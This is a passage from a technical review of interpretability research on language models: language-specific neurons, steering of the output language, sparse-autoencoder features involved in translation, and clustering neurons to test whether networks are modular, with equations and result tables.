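where pₖ(v) is the density of value v for language k. In the example, French and Spanish overlap by 0.75, and English overlaps with neither. The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. It keeps the neuron if that overlap falls below a threshold, and assigns it to the smaller group. The example neuron would be an English neuron. A neuron may also belong to a group of several languages.

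The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, again with seven languages. They replaced each selected neuron's value with its average over the other languages, and measured the rise in the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Their selectivity score is a ratio:

selectivity = (rise in loss for the neurons' own languages) / (rise in loss for all other languages)

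In Llama, ablating the neurons for single languages raised the loss on their own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as ablating LAPE neurons did on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a translation test set. With equal numbers of neurons, the selectivity score was 4 to 8 times that of LAPE in Llama and 18 to 32 times in SmolLM3. Because this score is a ratio, it can be very high even when the damage is small. The neurons that both methods selected scored 203 on Wikipedia text because ablating them hardly affected other languages, but it raised the loss on their own language by only 0.265. LangSpec-F1 avoids this problem because its recall depends on the size of the drop.

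The new method also found English neurons that LAPE had missed. Removing the English neurons found by LAPE did no measurable damage, while removing the new ones raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to less than a quarter of its original value. Removing the neurons associated only with Chinese had almost no effect (0.01). About 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, most often Japanese. Removing the group shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

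The method selects neurons with widely separated averages, so replacing one average with another changes their values a lot, which could do damage whatever the neurons encode. As a control, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss on the target language by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and harmed the other languages just as much as the target.

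Removing language neurons also harms reading comprehension. On Belebele, Llama answered 47% of the questions correctly on average, and removing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 4.9 points, or 22% of its margin above guessing. Removing LAPE neurons lowered it by 2.8 points. Scores in the other languages hardly changed on average. The pattern was reversed in LLaMA2-7B, where removing the relevance-based neurons did more damage but spread it over several languages. The drop in a language's own score suggests that the model needs these neurons for part of its reading ability in that language, but that most of the ability does not depend on them. *LangFIR* (2026) reports similarly selective damage from removing sparse features, with English as an exception.

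### Language or script

Language neurons might respond to a language or only to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tests this by comparing Hindi in its native script with the same sentences in Latin letters. The researchers ran LAPE separately on each version in Llama-3.2-1B and found nearly disjoint groups of neurons. Across languages with other scripts, the groups for native and romanised text typically had an IoU below 0.3, and romanised text shared almost no neurons with English. The same held in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although these models could translate romanised text reasonably well. A model can evidently understand Hindi while using few of the neurons that LAPE would identify as Hindi neurons.

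Word order mattered much less. When the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, LAPE still selected a large share of the same language neurons, often more than 70% for languages with distinctive scripts such as Chinese and Thai. They then set two groups of neurons to 0 in Llama-3.2-1B. LAPE selects the first group with or without shuffling and the second only when word order is normal. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's.

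| Language | Neurons set to 0 | Perplexity ratio | Ratio for random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Stable under shuffling | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| English | Only with normal word order | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Hindi | Stable under shuffling | 2.79 | 1.06 |
| Hindi | Only with normal word order | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Removing the stable neurons nearly tripled perplexity on Hindi and made the model mix scripts within words and switch language abruptly. Removing the order-sensitive neurons changed little, and slightly lowered perplexity on English. So the language neurons that matter most seem to respond to words and characters regardless of order. But the stable group is probably larger, because most neurons survive shuffling, and comparing the two groups does not account for the difference in size.

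The results for script do not clearly support the paper's broader conclusion that neurons stable under either kind of change matter most. Replacing the values of neurons common to native and romanised text with their averages for another language changed perplexity by only 5%. Neurons specific to native Hindi script had a much larger effect. When their values were set to the English averages, perplexity rose to 7.74 times its original value in Llama-3-8B but fell to 0.31 times in Llama-3.2-1B, because the smaller model switched from Hindi to fluent English. A fall in perplexity can therefore mean that the model has stopped writing in the original language.

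### Forcing a language and falling back to another

That switch from Hindi to English is an unplanned case of steering. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to control the output language on purpose, with 21 languages and neurons chosen by LAPE. Earlier studies had replaced a neuron's value with its average or median for the desired language. Gurgurov and colleagues instead added to the existing value a, as Antverg and Belinkov had done in BERT. The amount they added was the average b:

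a ← a + b

The researchers could also switch off the neurons of the input language, usually by multiplying their activations by 0. They tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each language and trying to force it to answer in another. The table shows how often the answer came out in the intended language.

| Intervention | Top 1% of neurons | Top 5% of neurons |
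|---|---|---|
| Replace values for the new language | 23% | 33% |
| Add values for the new language | 31% | 43% |
| Switch off the old language and replace | 36% | 43% |
| Switch off the old language and add | 42% | 55% |

Forcing the model to answer in a particular language was easier for languages with more training data, such as Chinese and German. It may also have changed the content of its answers. When asked in Russian where it came from and forced to answer in German, the model answered that it came from Germany. When asked its name in French, it answered in Korean and gave a Korean name.

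Gurgurov and colleagues also added activation to the target language's neurons while Llama and Mistral-Nemo translated the FLORES test set, and report gains of up to 10%. These gains are weak evidence of what the neurons do, because the prompt already named the target language and the steering can only have strengthened that instruction. Neurons of related languages often helped too, and some Romance and Germanic languages even improved with the neurons for Chinese and Tibetan. They attribute this to the size of those groups and their partial overlap with others, but steering random neurons would have been a useful control.

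Steering seems to achieve much less when the model already knows which language to use. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested it on instruction-tuned models with prompts that specified the language. On average, it reduced output in the wrong language by 0.83% and improved performance by 0.1%, and the effects varied between models and tasks. They say the effects are small because the neurons affect meaning as well as language, and because the intervention often doesn't raise the probability of words in the right language enough for one of them to become the most likely next word. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* also found that perplexity rises with the number of neurons set, which indicates worse text.

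Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off neurons without activating any others. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 70 English questions and removed the neurons of more and more languages:

| Languages switched off | Languages that appeared instead |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
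| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

These are called "fallback" languages. The model has a kind of ranking of languages and moves down it as they become unavailable. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order. So the model can still answer without the neurons of one language, and if those neurons have a function, it is to make the model use that language.

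The preference for English was hard to remove. Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French even with those neurons switched off, which Gurgurov and colleagues take as a sign of strong built-in preferences. The distribution-aware study of the same model suggests another explanation. It found that 63–72% of the English neurons have negative average activations on English text, where LAPE cannot detect them. Setting the 61 English neurons from LAPE to their English averages switched the model from other languages into English 97% of the time, but moving them the other way switched it out of English only 1% of the time. Using the neurons with negative averages switched it out of English 75% of the time. The neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues switched off may therefore not have included the ones that keep the model in English.

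### Neurons that move between languages

Several studies suggest that language models first convert a sentence into a representation shared by all languages, process it there, and then convert the result into the output language. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that carry out these two conversions in three 32-layer models, using Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. They defined a neuron's value as the product of the two branches of the gated layer.

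They represented each language in each layer by the average of its sentence vectors, and the shared space by an average over English sentences and their translations. A neuron's score measures how much closer it moves a sentence toward the target average c:

score = average over sentences of [ sim(h + αv, c) − sim(h, c) ]

where h is the sentence's vector just before the feed-forward layer, α is the neuron's value, v is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and sim is cosine similarity. Neurons in layers 1 to 20 that move sentences toward the shared space are Type-1 neurons, and neurons in layers 21 to 32 that move them toward a particular language are Type-2 neurons.

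Setting the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons to 0, about 0.2% of all neurons in LLaMA3-8B, largely removed the gap in vector similarity between translations and unrelated sentences. The effect was clearer for Japanese and Korean than for Dutch and Italian. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Question answering was then tested on questions that the intact model answered mostly correctly, using F1 scores for the words of the answer.

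| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without Type-1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The neurons are clearly necessary for these answers in Dutch and Italian, but the pattern across languages does not fit the explanation well. The answers worsened least in Japanese and Korean. If answers get worse because sentences can no longer reach the shared space, these two languages should have had the largest drop, because they start furthest from English and their vectors were affected most.

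This result could also come from a weakness in the score, which gives high values to neurons that push almost every sentence in the same direction. These could include neurons like C in the first section's example, whose value is large and nearly constant. Replacing each neuron's value with its average instead of 0 would show how much of the loss comes from removing these near-constant values.

Type-1 neurons are mostly not specific to one language. Dutch and Italian share most of them (an IoU of 0.75), and their activity is a poor indicator of the input language. Type-2 neurons are more specific, and Tezuka and Inoue believe that many of the language neurons found in earlier studies are Type-2.

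### Choosing the language and carrying the meaning

Translation needs both functions, because the model has to write in the right language and say what the source says. Studies of neurons have tested the two very unevenly. The fallback experiments show that switching off neurons changes the output language, but their prompts were questions, not sentences to translate. The studies that switched off language neurons in these models measured perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy, mathematics or answer quality, and none scored translations. Gurgurov and colleagues scored translations, but only when adding activity to neurons.

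Researchers have tested both functions on translation itself by ablating attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues found that removing language heads mainly caused output in the wrong language, while removing translation heads mainly damaged its meaning. They also gave the model a source sentence without any instruction to translate, and added the average output of about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads. The translations were about as good as with a normal instruction. Quality dropped little when the additions from the translation heads came from another language pair, so the part that carries the meaning does not seem to depend much on the languages involved.

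A similar test on neurons would remove the Vietnamese ones, then translate into and from Vietnamese, counting wrong-language output and errors of meaning separately. If the neurons only select the output language, translation into Vietnamese should fail and translation from Vietnamese should be almost unaffected. There is some reason to expect damage in both directions, because in the reading tests the model without its Vietnamese neurons was worse at questions about Vietnamese texts, which it could answer without writing Vietnamese.

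## Groups of features that carry out translation

Researchers find language neurons by comparing texts in different languages, so those neurons may have nothing to do with translation. In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead selected neurons by the task a user gives the model.

### Neurons ranked by capability

Xiao and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They sampled 1,000 conversations for each of seven capabilities: translation, linguistic analysis, coding, mathematics, knowledge, ethics and writing. For every neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over each conversation and sorted the conversations by that average. For a good translation neuron, the translation conversations are at the top of the list.

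They scored each neuron by average precision. For each translation conversation in the list, they computed the share of conversations up to and including it that were translations, then averaged these shares. If there are three translation conversations, in places 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the score is 0.92. A neuron that does not respond to translation would score about 0.14, because one conversation in seven is a translation. In most layers, the best translation neuron scored above 0.8.

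The researchers then zeroed the top 5% of neurons for each capability and measured perplexity on all seven. Perplexity generally rose most for the capability whose neurons were zeroed. But zeroing the translation neurons in Mistral clearly harmed all seven capabilities, as did zeroing the knowledge neurons in Llama. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these groups include neurons that are active on most inputs. The groups for translation and linguistic analysis also overlapped more than the 0.05 expected of random groups, and the researchers attribute this to the need for grammatical output.

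The translation neurons may partly be responding to the language of the text rather than to translation. The translation conversations contain far more French and Chinese than the other conversations, and Xiao and colleagues link the high scores to text that looks unlike ordinary English. Comparing translations with questions asked and answered in French would have distinguished between the two explanations.

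### From neurons to sparse features

A polysemantic neuron, like the LSTM neuron for *no*, *nothing* and *appeal*, responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't attribute the damage from zeroing it to one function. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they store the concepts as overlapping directions.

The sparse autoencoders that Brinkmann and colleagues used for grammar try to recover these directions. They first compute how active each feature in the dictionary is (z), then rebuild the model's vector x from the active ones:

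z = φ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ vᵢ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions vᵢ to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The function φ sets most entries of z to 0, either by discarding values below a threshold or by keeping only the largest. One public set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, turns 2,304 numbers into 16,384 possible features. The hope is that a feature comes closer than a neuron to responding to a single condition, which *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. Researchers can check this for a given feature by reading the inputs that activate it most.

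There are two ways to ablate a feature, and only one keeps the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose x = (2.1, 1.0) and the dictionary reconstructs it as 1 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1.5 · (1, 0) = (2.1, 0.8), leaving an error of (0, 0.2). Subtracting the first feature from x, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does, gives (1.5, 0.2) and keeps the error. Dropping the feature from the reconstruction gives (1.5, 0), so some of the measured change may come from losing the error. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this problem by also running the comparison model on the reconstruction.

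### Linking features that are active together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. One of their tasks was to translate 11 English words into Spanish, French and German, which the intact model did without error. A prompt gave the translations of *sing*, *he* and *bird* and then asked for that of another word, such as *love*. They processed each prompt in five steps:

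1. In every layer, keep each feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link a feature to one in the next layer if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and features left without links.
4. Treat each set of linked features as a component.
5. Set all the features of one component to 0 and measure the KL divergence of the next-word probabilities.

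Usually only two or three components had a large effect. For *love*, the top three in each language corresponded to either the word or the target language. Deng and colleagues hand-picked components that seemed relevant and combined them. Their final word component for *love* contains the features that recur in all three languages, and the Spanish component contains those that recur for all the words.

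The links are weaker evidence that features work together than they seem. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and two features that are active only on *love* correlate perfectly no matter how strongly each one activates. The method may therefore group features because they respond to the same token, even if neither feeds into the other.

The table shows the most likely next token and its probability in percent, before and after each ablation.

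| Prompt | Intact model | Without the word component | Without the language component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *love* into Spanish | Amor, 41 | quotation mark, 5.9 | Love, 42 |
| *love* into French | Amour, 35 | Le, 15 | Love, 42 |
| *love* into German | Liebe, 66 | Du, 9.0 | love, 16 |
| *red* into Spanish | rojo, 38 | La, 3.5 | Red, 27 |
| *red* into French | Rouge, 43 | La, 4.2 | Red, 36 |
| *red* into German | Rot, 51 | quotation mark, 4.6 | red, 30 |

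Without the word component, the model can no longer identify the word to translate, but many of its guesses are still words in the target language. Without the language component, it repeats the English word. The two ablations cause different failures, much as removing language heads and translation heads did for Lasnier and colleagues. Ablating the German component had a weaker effect on *love*, with *Liebe* keeping a probability of 13%, just behind *love* itself. For *red*, some of the probability moved to the Spanish and French words.

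Losing the word is less informative about translation than losing the language, because all the word components begin in the first layer. Removing one may amount to deleting *love* from the prompt, and no system could then translate it. The language components lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the network, so they are better candidates for a part that does some of the translating.

### Replacing one word or language with another

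Deng and colleagues also removed one component and amplified another, raising each of its features by a fixed fraction of its highest observed activation. They used a new prompt, a direct question without examples, so success could not depend on the wording of the original prompts. These are again the most likely next tokens:

| Question | *red* instead of *love* | Another language | The third language |
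|---|---|---|---|
| *love* in Spanish | rojo, 43 | French: amour, 14 | German: Liebe, 71 |
| *love* in French | rouge, 44 | Spanish: amor, 41 | German: Liebe, 68 |
| *love* in German | rot, 53 | Spanish: amor, 50 | French: amour, 14 |

Amplifying French barely worked, giving *amour* a probability of 14% from either starting language. Replacing both the word and the language made the model answer a question about *love* in German with *rouge*, at a probability of 45%.

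Across all the words, replacing the word changed the answer as intended in 75% of attempts, replacing the language in 98%, and replacing both in 64%. The average success rate for replacing both ranged from 100% when the new word was *love* to 10% when it was *fish*. Some failures show that information about a word extends beyond its component. When the researchers replaced *fish* with another word, the model often answered with words such as *sea*, *river* or *boat*.

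Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strengths that gave the highest success rates on these same tasks, so the reported rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Doubling the strength chosen for words lowered success from 75% to 51%, and tripling it lowered success to 18%. Like any shift, amplification shows that a component can control the output, but not that the model needs it.

Their test of selectivity bears more directly on whether the model has modules. Removing the translation components left accuracy at 100% on facts about countries and on transformations of verbs, such as forming the past tense, but lowered it to 83% on translations other than the one targeted. Removing the components for verb transformations was less selective, lowering accuracy to 64% on translation and 73% on countries. The translation components are therefore fairly selective, at least relative to these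 two tasks, but translation also depends on features that the method assigned to verb transformations.

Deng and colleagues compared whole components with single features only on the country facts, not on translation. Using a whole component to replace a fact or country succeeded 93% to 96% of the time, while using only the most influential feature succeeded 83% of the time, so a single feature accounted for most of the effect.

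### Features that start a translation

Instruction-tuned models sometimes chat about or continue a sentence they should translate. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B-IT that prevent this. They used 98 English–Chinese sentence pairs to find the features and about 900 others to test them.

The researchers first selected the 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of the samples on the last source token, the name of the target language or the last token of the prompt. They then set each feature to a high value α and recorded how the reconstruction changed. They scaled these changes to length 1 and measured how well a single direction accounted for them. They kept the 45 features whose alignment with the main direction of their layer was above 0.95.

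Wu and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the features have the same function. But the reconstruction is a weighted sum, so changing feature j from its value aⱼ to α always changes it by

(α − aⱼ) vⱼ

The dictionary's direction vⱼ is the same for every sentence, so the score measures how nearly parallel the features' directions are, not what later layers do with them. Only the intervention that followed tests the features' function.

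The researchers multiplied the features' activations by 0 or 2 at every step of generation. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score that follows human judgement more closely than BLEU does. They also had a language model flag hallucinations, which they defined as unfaithful translations, including output in the wrong language, untranslated text and needless repetition. Removing the high-consistency features in layer 25 raised the hallucination rate from 19% to about 67% and lowered COMET from 73.6 to about 65. Removing the low-consistency candidates had a negligible effect.

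This large effect on whole sentences is stronger evidence of necessity than one-word prompts provide. However, layer 25 is at the end of the model, where a feature can do little except raise or lower the scores of particular next words. Its features may help produce the first words of a translation without organising the task as a whole.

Wu and colleagues then amplified two single features from layers 12 and 13, which they had found using only English–Chinese, and translated from English into four languages. Each cell shows the COMET score and the hallucination rate.

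| Target language | Unmodified | Layer 12 feature doubled | Layer 13 feature doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.6, 19.2% | 78.0, 10.4% | 77.8, 10.2% |
| Japanese | 44.8, 30.8% | 47.6, 17.9% | 48.0, 20.4% |
| Russian | 54.4, 29.5% | 55.6, 16.4% | 57.2, 19.3% |
| Arabic | 40.5, 42.5% | 42.0, 29.5% | 42.4, 32.8% |

Both features helped in all four languages, so they are not specific to Chinese. They seem to make the model announce the translation with an opening such as "Translation:". The share of Arabic outputs containing such an opening rose from 46% to 77%. Most of the improvement is in the hallucination rate, as expected if the features help the model start the right task. Wu and colleagues did not test whether removing the features also makes the model worse at following other instructions, such as a request for a summary, so the features may belong to a more general mechanism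 for following instructions.

The researchers also used the high-consistency features to choose training data. From 100,000 English–Chinese pairs, they selected good translations on which the features were least active, reasoning that the model had failed to recognise these as translation tasks. They compared this with three other ways of choosing 20,000 pairs for Gemma-2-2B-IT:

| Selection | COMET | Hallucination rate |
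|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.49 | 3.62% |
| Highest quality | 83.32 | 2.12% |
| High quality, highest training loss | 82.14 | 4.32% |
| High quality, least active features | 83.37 | 0.90% |

Using feature activity to select training data raised COMET by only 0.05 points over selecting by quality alone, but the hallucination rate more than halved. Training on the selected half of the data matched training on the full set (83.68 against 83.58). Features from the 2B model were also useful for selecting data for the 9B Gemma model, but not for an 8B LLaMA model. These results show that feature activity is a useful signal of what is difficult for a model, but features can provide this signal without being necessary for translation.

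*The Interlingua Hypothesis* holds that models translate mainly by reusing their abilities in each language. The paper gives each source language and each target language a single number, and the sums of these numbers explained 93% of the variation in BLEU between language pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B. This evidence is correlational. If the account is right, a dedicated translation group could be small and may do little beyond getting the model to translate.

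### Parts of the network or parts of the dictionary

A feature is a direction in the residual stream. Many heads and feed-forward neurons contribute to it, and it has no weights of its own in the model. Removing a feature changes the network's computation, and the resulting damage shows that the model was using something along that direction. But how the vector is divided into directions depends on the dictionary, and another dictionary may give different features.

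Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. With 131,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to decompose activations, without assuming it lists the features the model uses. Small dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of features across five runs with a dictionary of only 15 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones often do not.

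This instability may matter less for groups than for single features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features which rarely reappear individually still lie in regions of the activation space that do reappear. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same region with different sets of directions. If so, removing the whole group should have a similar effect with either dictionary, even when no feature in one has an exact match in the other.

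The number of features in a group also varies with the dictionary. Hoang and colleagues looked for features that translate single words at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Using three types of sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features each, they found 27, 14 and 16. The model and the task were the same each time, so these numbers don't measure the size of a translation module in the network. Most of the features they found for in-context tasks were specific to one task, though a few recurred across copying, rule-following and translation.

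They also removed the same feature in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the output scores rarely formed one stable direction. This is unsurprising for features that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, since the word to be promoted changes with the word to be translated. A feature can matter for translation without pushing the output toward any particular word, and a score based only on the feature's fixed direction, like that of Wu and colleagues, will not detect this.

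Successful steering also does not show that a dictionary has found the network's own units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the dictionaries at random values during training. When a classifier could use five features, the frozen versions did only 3–8% worse than the fully trained ones. Hoang and colleagues note that edits with frozen dictionaries worked about as well as edits with fully trained ones.

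When Deng and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with transcoders, which learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input through sparse features, replacing the target language succeeded only about 27% of the time. For some prompts, they could remove nearly all of the most active features without changing the answer. They suspect that some of the relevant information lay in the part of the layer's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Their main method also discards frequently active features, even though removing those features made the model's output incoherent. The components it finds are therefore an incomplete account of what the model needs to translate.

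A direct test would be to train two dictionaries, find the group in one, and remove its counterpart in the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes such a procedure for image models. It compares the effect of removing a feature with that of removing its match, and also tries combinations of several features, because one dictionary may split a feature that another keeps whole.

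### Random groups of equal size

Neither Deng's translation experiment nor Wu's compared the chosen features with random ones. Wu's low-consistency candidates partly serve as a control, but the three consistency groups may differ in how many features they contain and how active those features are.

A random group of the same size is a demanding control for neurons, since most neurons contribute something to most words, but it is nearly useless for sparse features. If 100 of a layer's 16,384 features are active on a given token, a random set of 45 contains on average 0.3 active ones. Zeroing that set usually changes nothing, because its features were already at 0. Any group of features that is active on translation prompts would look important by comparison, even one that only responds to punctuation.

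A fair control must therefore use the same number of random features, and they must be active on translation prompts about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Deng's word components might well pass such a test, but that would show only that the model needs information about which word it is translating. Passing would be more informative for the language components and Wu's features.

The number of random groups matters too. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares each candidate group of heads with five random groups, so ablating a group with no special role would still do the most damage one time in six. With 20 random groups the chance is one in 21, which is still high after testing 1,004 candidates or picking the best of many components by hand.

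## Clustering neurons and removing the clusters

Most of the experiments described so far started with a function, such as tense, French or translation, and then looked for the neurons that serve it. This approach nearly always finds a group, because some neurons must rank highest for any function, whether or not the network has a separate part for it. The most direct test of modularity instead sorts all the neurons into groups without using labels, removes one group at a time, and compares the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size.

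No published study seems to have clustered a translation model's neurons and then removed the clusters. Bau and colleagues came close by finding important neurons without labels, but they ranked neurons one by one instead of grouping them. Xiao and colleagues removed neurons for seven capabilities of language models and left clustering to future work. *NEAT* (2025) zeroes a whole cluster of a language model's neurons at once, but it forms the clusters from one score per neuron, for a concept chosen in advance, so each cluster is only a set of neurons that rank near each other. The full test has been done on networks that classify images.

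### Grouping neurons by their connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Every neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of the line is the absolute value of the weight between them. (In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, a neuron is the output of one filter at all positions.) They then looked for groups with strong connections inside and weak connections to the rest, and scored each division of the network by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

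n-cut = Σ over groups (strength of the connections that leave the group) / (sum of the connection strengths of its neurons)

Suppose neurons A and C in one layer feed neurons B and D in the next. The weights are 4 from A to B, 4 from C to D, 1 from A to D and 1 from C to B. Each neuron's weights add up to 5, so any two neurons have a total of 10. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, 2 of each group's 10 connects it to the other group, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Pairing A with D and C with B gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. A low n-cut means that the network divides into groups with weak connections between them.

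Even a network without real structure has a best division. So Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. If a shuffle of the small example gives A both strong connections, the best division into two groups scores about 1.1. The original network is therefore easier to divide than one would expect from its weights alone.

Finding the division with the lowest score is NP-hard, so the researchers approximated it with spectral clustering. They gave each neuron a set of coordinates, so that strongly connected neurons tend to lie close together, and then sorted the neurons into 12 groups by position. If every neuron spread its connections evenly over the 12 groups, the n-cut would be about 11. Untrained networks for recognising handwritten digits or items of clothing scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

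Training usually lowered the score, but comparisons with shuffled networks gave mixed results. Fully connected networks trained with dropout were typically easier to divide than their shuffled versions. A mid-sized convolutional network for small photographs usually was not easier to divide, unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning of weak weights. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably easier to divide than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

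Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separable parts produces a more divided network. They put two digits side by side in one image. In the first task, both digits belonged to the same class. In the second, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should be easier if it processes the halves separately. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, networks trained on the second task were easier to divide than networks trained on the first, though their absolute n-cut was no lower.

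All of this concerns wiring, which does not guarantee separate functions.

### Comparing clusters with random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups also affect what the network does. They built the graph either from the weights, as before, or by joining neurons according to how strongly their activations correlate, positively or negatively, over a set of images. For each kind of graph, they clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, using 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for the largest. They then switched off the members of a cluster that lie in the same layer, by setting all weights into and out of them to 0, and measured the drop in accuracy.

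Each cluster had 19 random groups for comparison, with the same number of neurons from the same layer. This gives every cluster a rank among 20, which the researchers turned into a number p between 0 and 1, where a low p means more damage than most random groups. They combined the ranks in a network into one figure:

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

If clusters were no different from random groups, the statistic would average 0.98. A second statistic compares the typical cluster with the typical random group. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ) over the clusters, where x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random groups. A value of 1 means equal damage, and 1.2 means that removing a cluster does roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group.

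The last column of the table makes the same comparison for unevenness across image classes, which is the difference between the largest and smallest drops in class accuracy. A cluster that serves only a few classes should have high unevenness. The ranges cover the four ways of clustering.

| Network and images | Fisher statistic for damage (chance 0.98) | Typical damage (chance 1) | Typical unevenness across classes (chance 1) |
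|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 |

The Fisher statistic was above chance in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, but the typical cluster did more damage than a random group in only 7 of them. Both results can hold because the logarithm in the statistic gives most weight to very low values of p. If four clusters out of ten do more damage than all 19 of their random groups (p = 0.025), and the other six do less damage than nearly all of theirs (p = 0.925), the statistic is 1.52, well above chance. So clustering finds some groups that matter more than random ones, but any given cluster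 may well matter less than a random group.

The last column is less favorable to modules. On average, removing a cluster harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group did, in every network and with every method. In VGG-16 this happened even though removing clusters did more damage overall. In the terms used for translation, some clusters were necessary but not selective, at least with respect to image classes.

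Image classes may be the wrong functions to look for, since a cluster could specialise in something that all classes require, such as texture. Hod and colleagues therefore also optimised an image for each cluster to excite all its neurons as strongly as possible. A single image usually excited a cluster more than it could excite a random group. In the VGG network for small photographs, it excited clusters based on correlated activations about twice as strongly. But neurons that tend to be active together should be easy to excite together, so the way these clusters were made largely explains the result. For clusters based on weights, where an advantage would mean more, it never exceeded about 20%, and in two of the networks some of these clusters did no better than random groups.

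Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it does not identify what a group does. Applying the test to Bau's English–Spanish model would mean clustering the 500 encoder neurons by correlation, zeroing one cluster at a time, and counting errors of tense, agreement and word choice separately. Clustering a Transformer's neurons by their weights would be harder. Its feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream, which all later layers read, so a graph that joins only adjacent layers would omit most of the connections.

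### Similar inputs or similar effects

The neurons in these clusters seem to respond to similar things without contributing to the same answers. This is what one would expect from the results of Lange and colleagues, who found that grouping neurons by what drives them and grouping them by what they affect produce different modules. They measured similarity in four ways:

| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Criterion |
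|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations rise and fall together over many images | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | changing the same pixels changes both | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | changing either one moves the same output scores | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the value of the other | Downstream |

Each measure came in a raw version and in one corrected for the neurons' scale, which makes eight. To score a grouping, the researchers used the modularity score Q from network science:

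Q = Σ over groups (w − s²)

Here w is the share of all similarity that lies between members of the group, and s is the share that involves any of its members. If a layer splits into two equal groups with no similarity between them, w and s are both 0.5 for each group, and Q is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. If similarity is spread evenly over a large layer, w is about 0.25 for each group, and Q is about 0.

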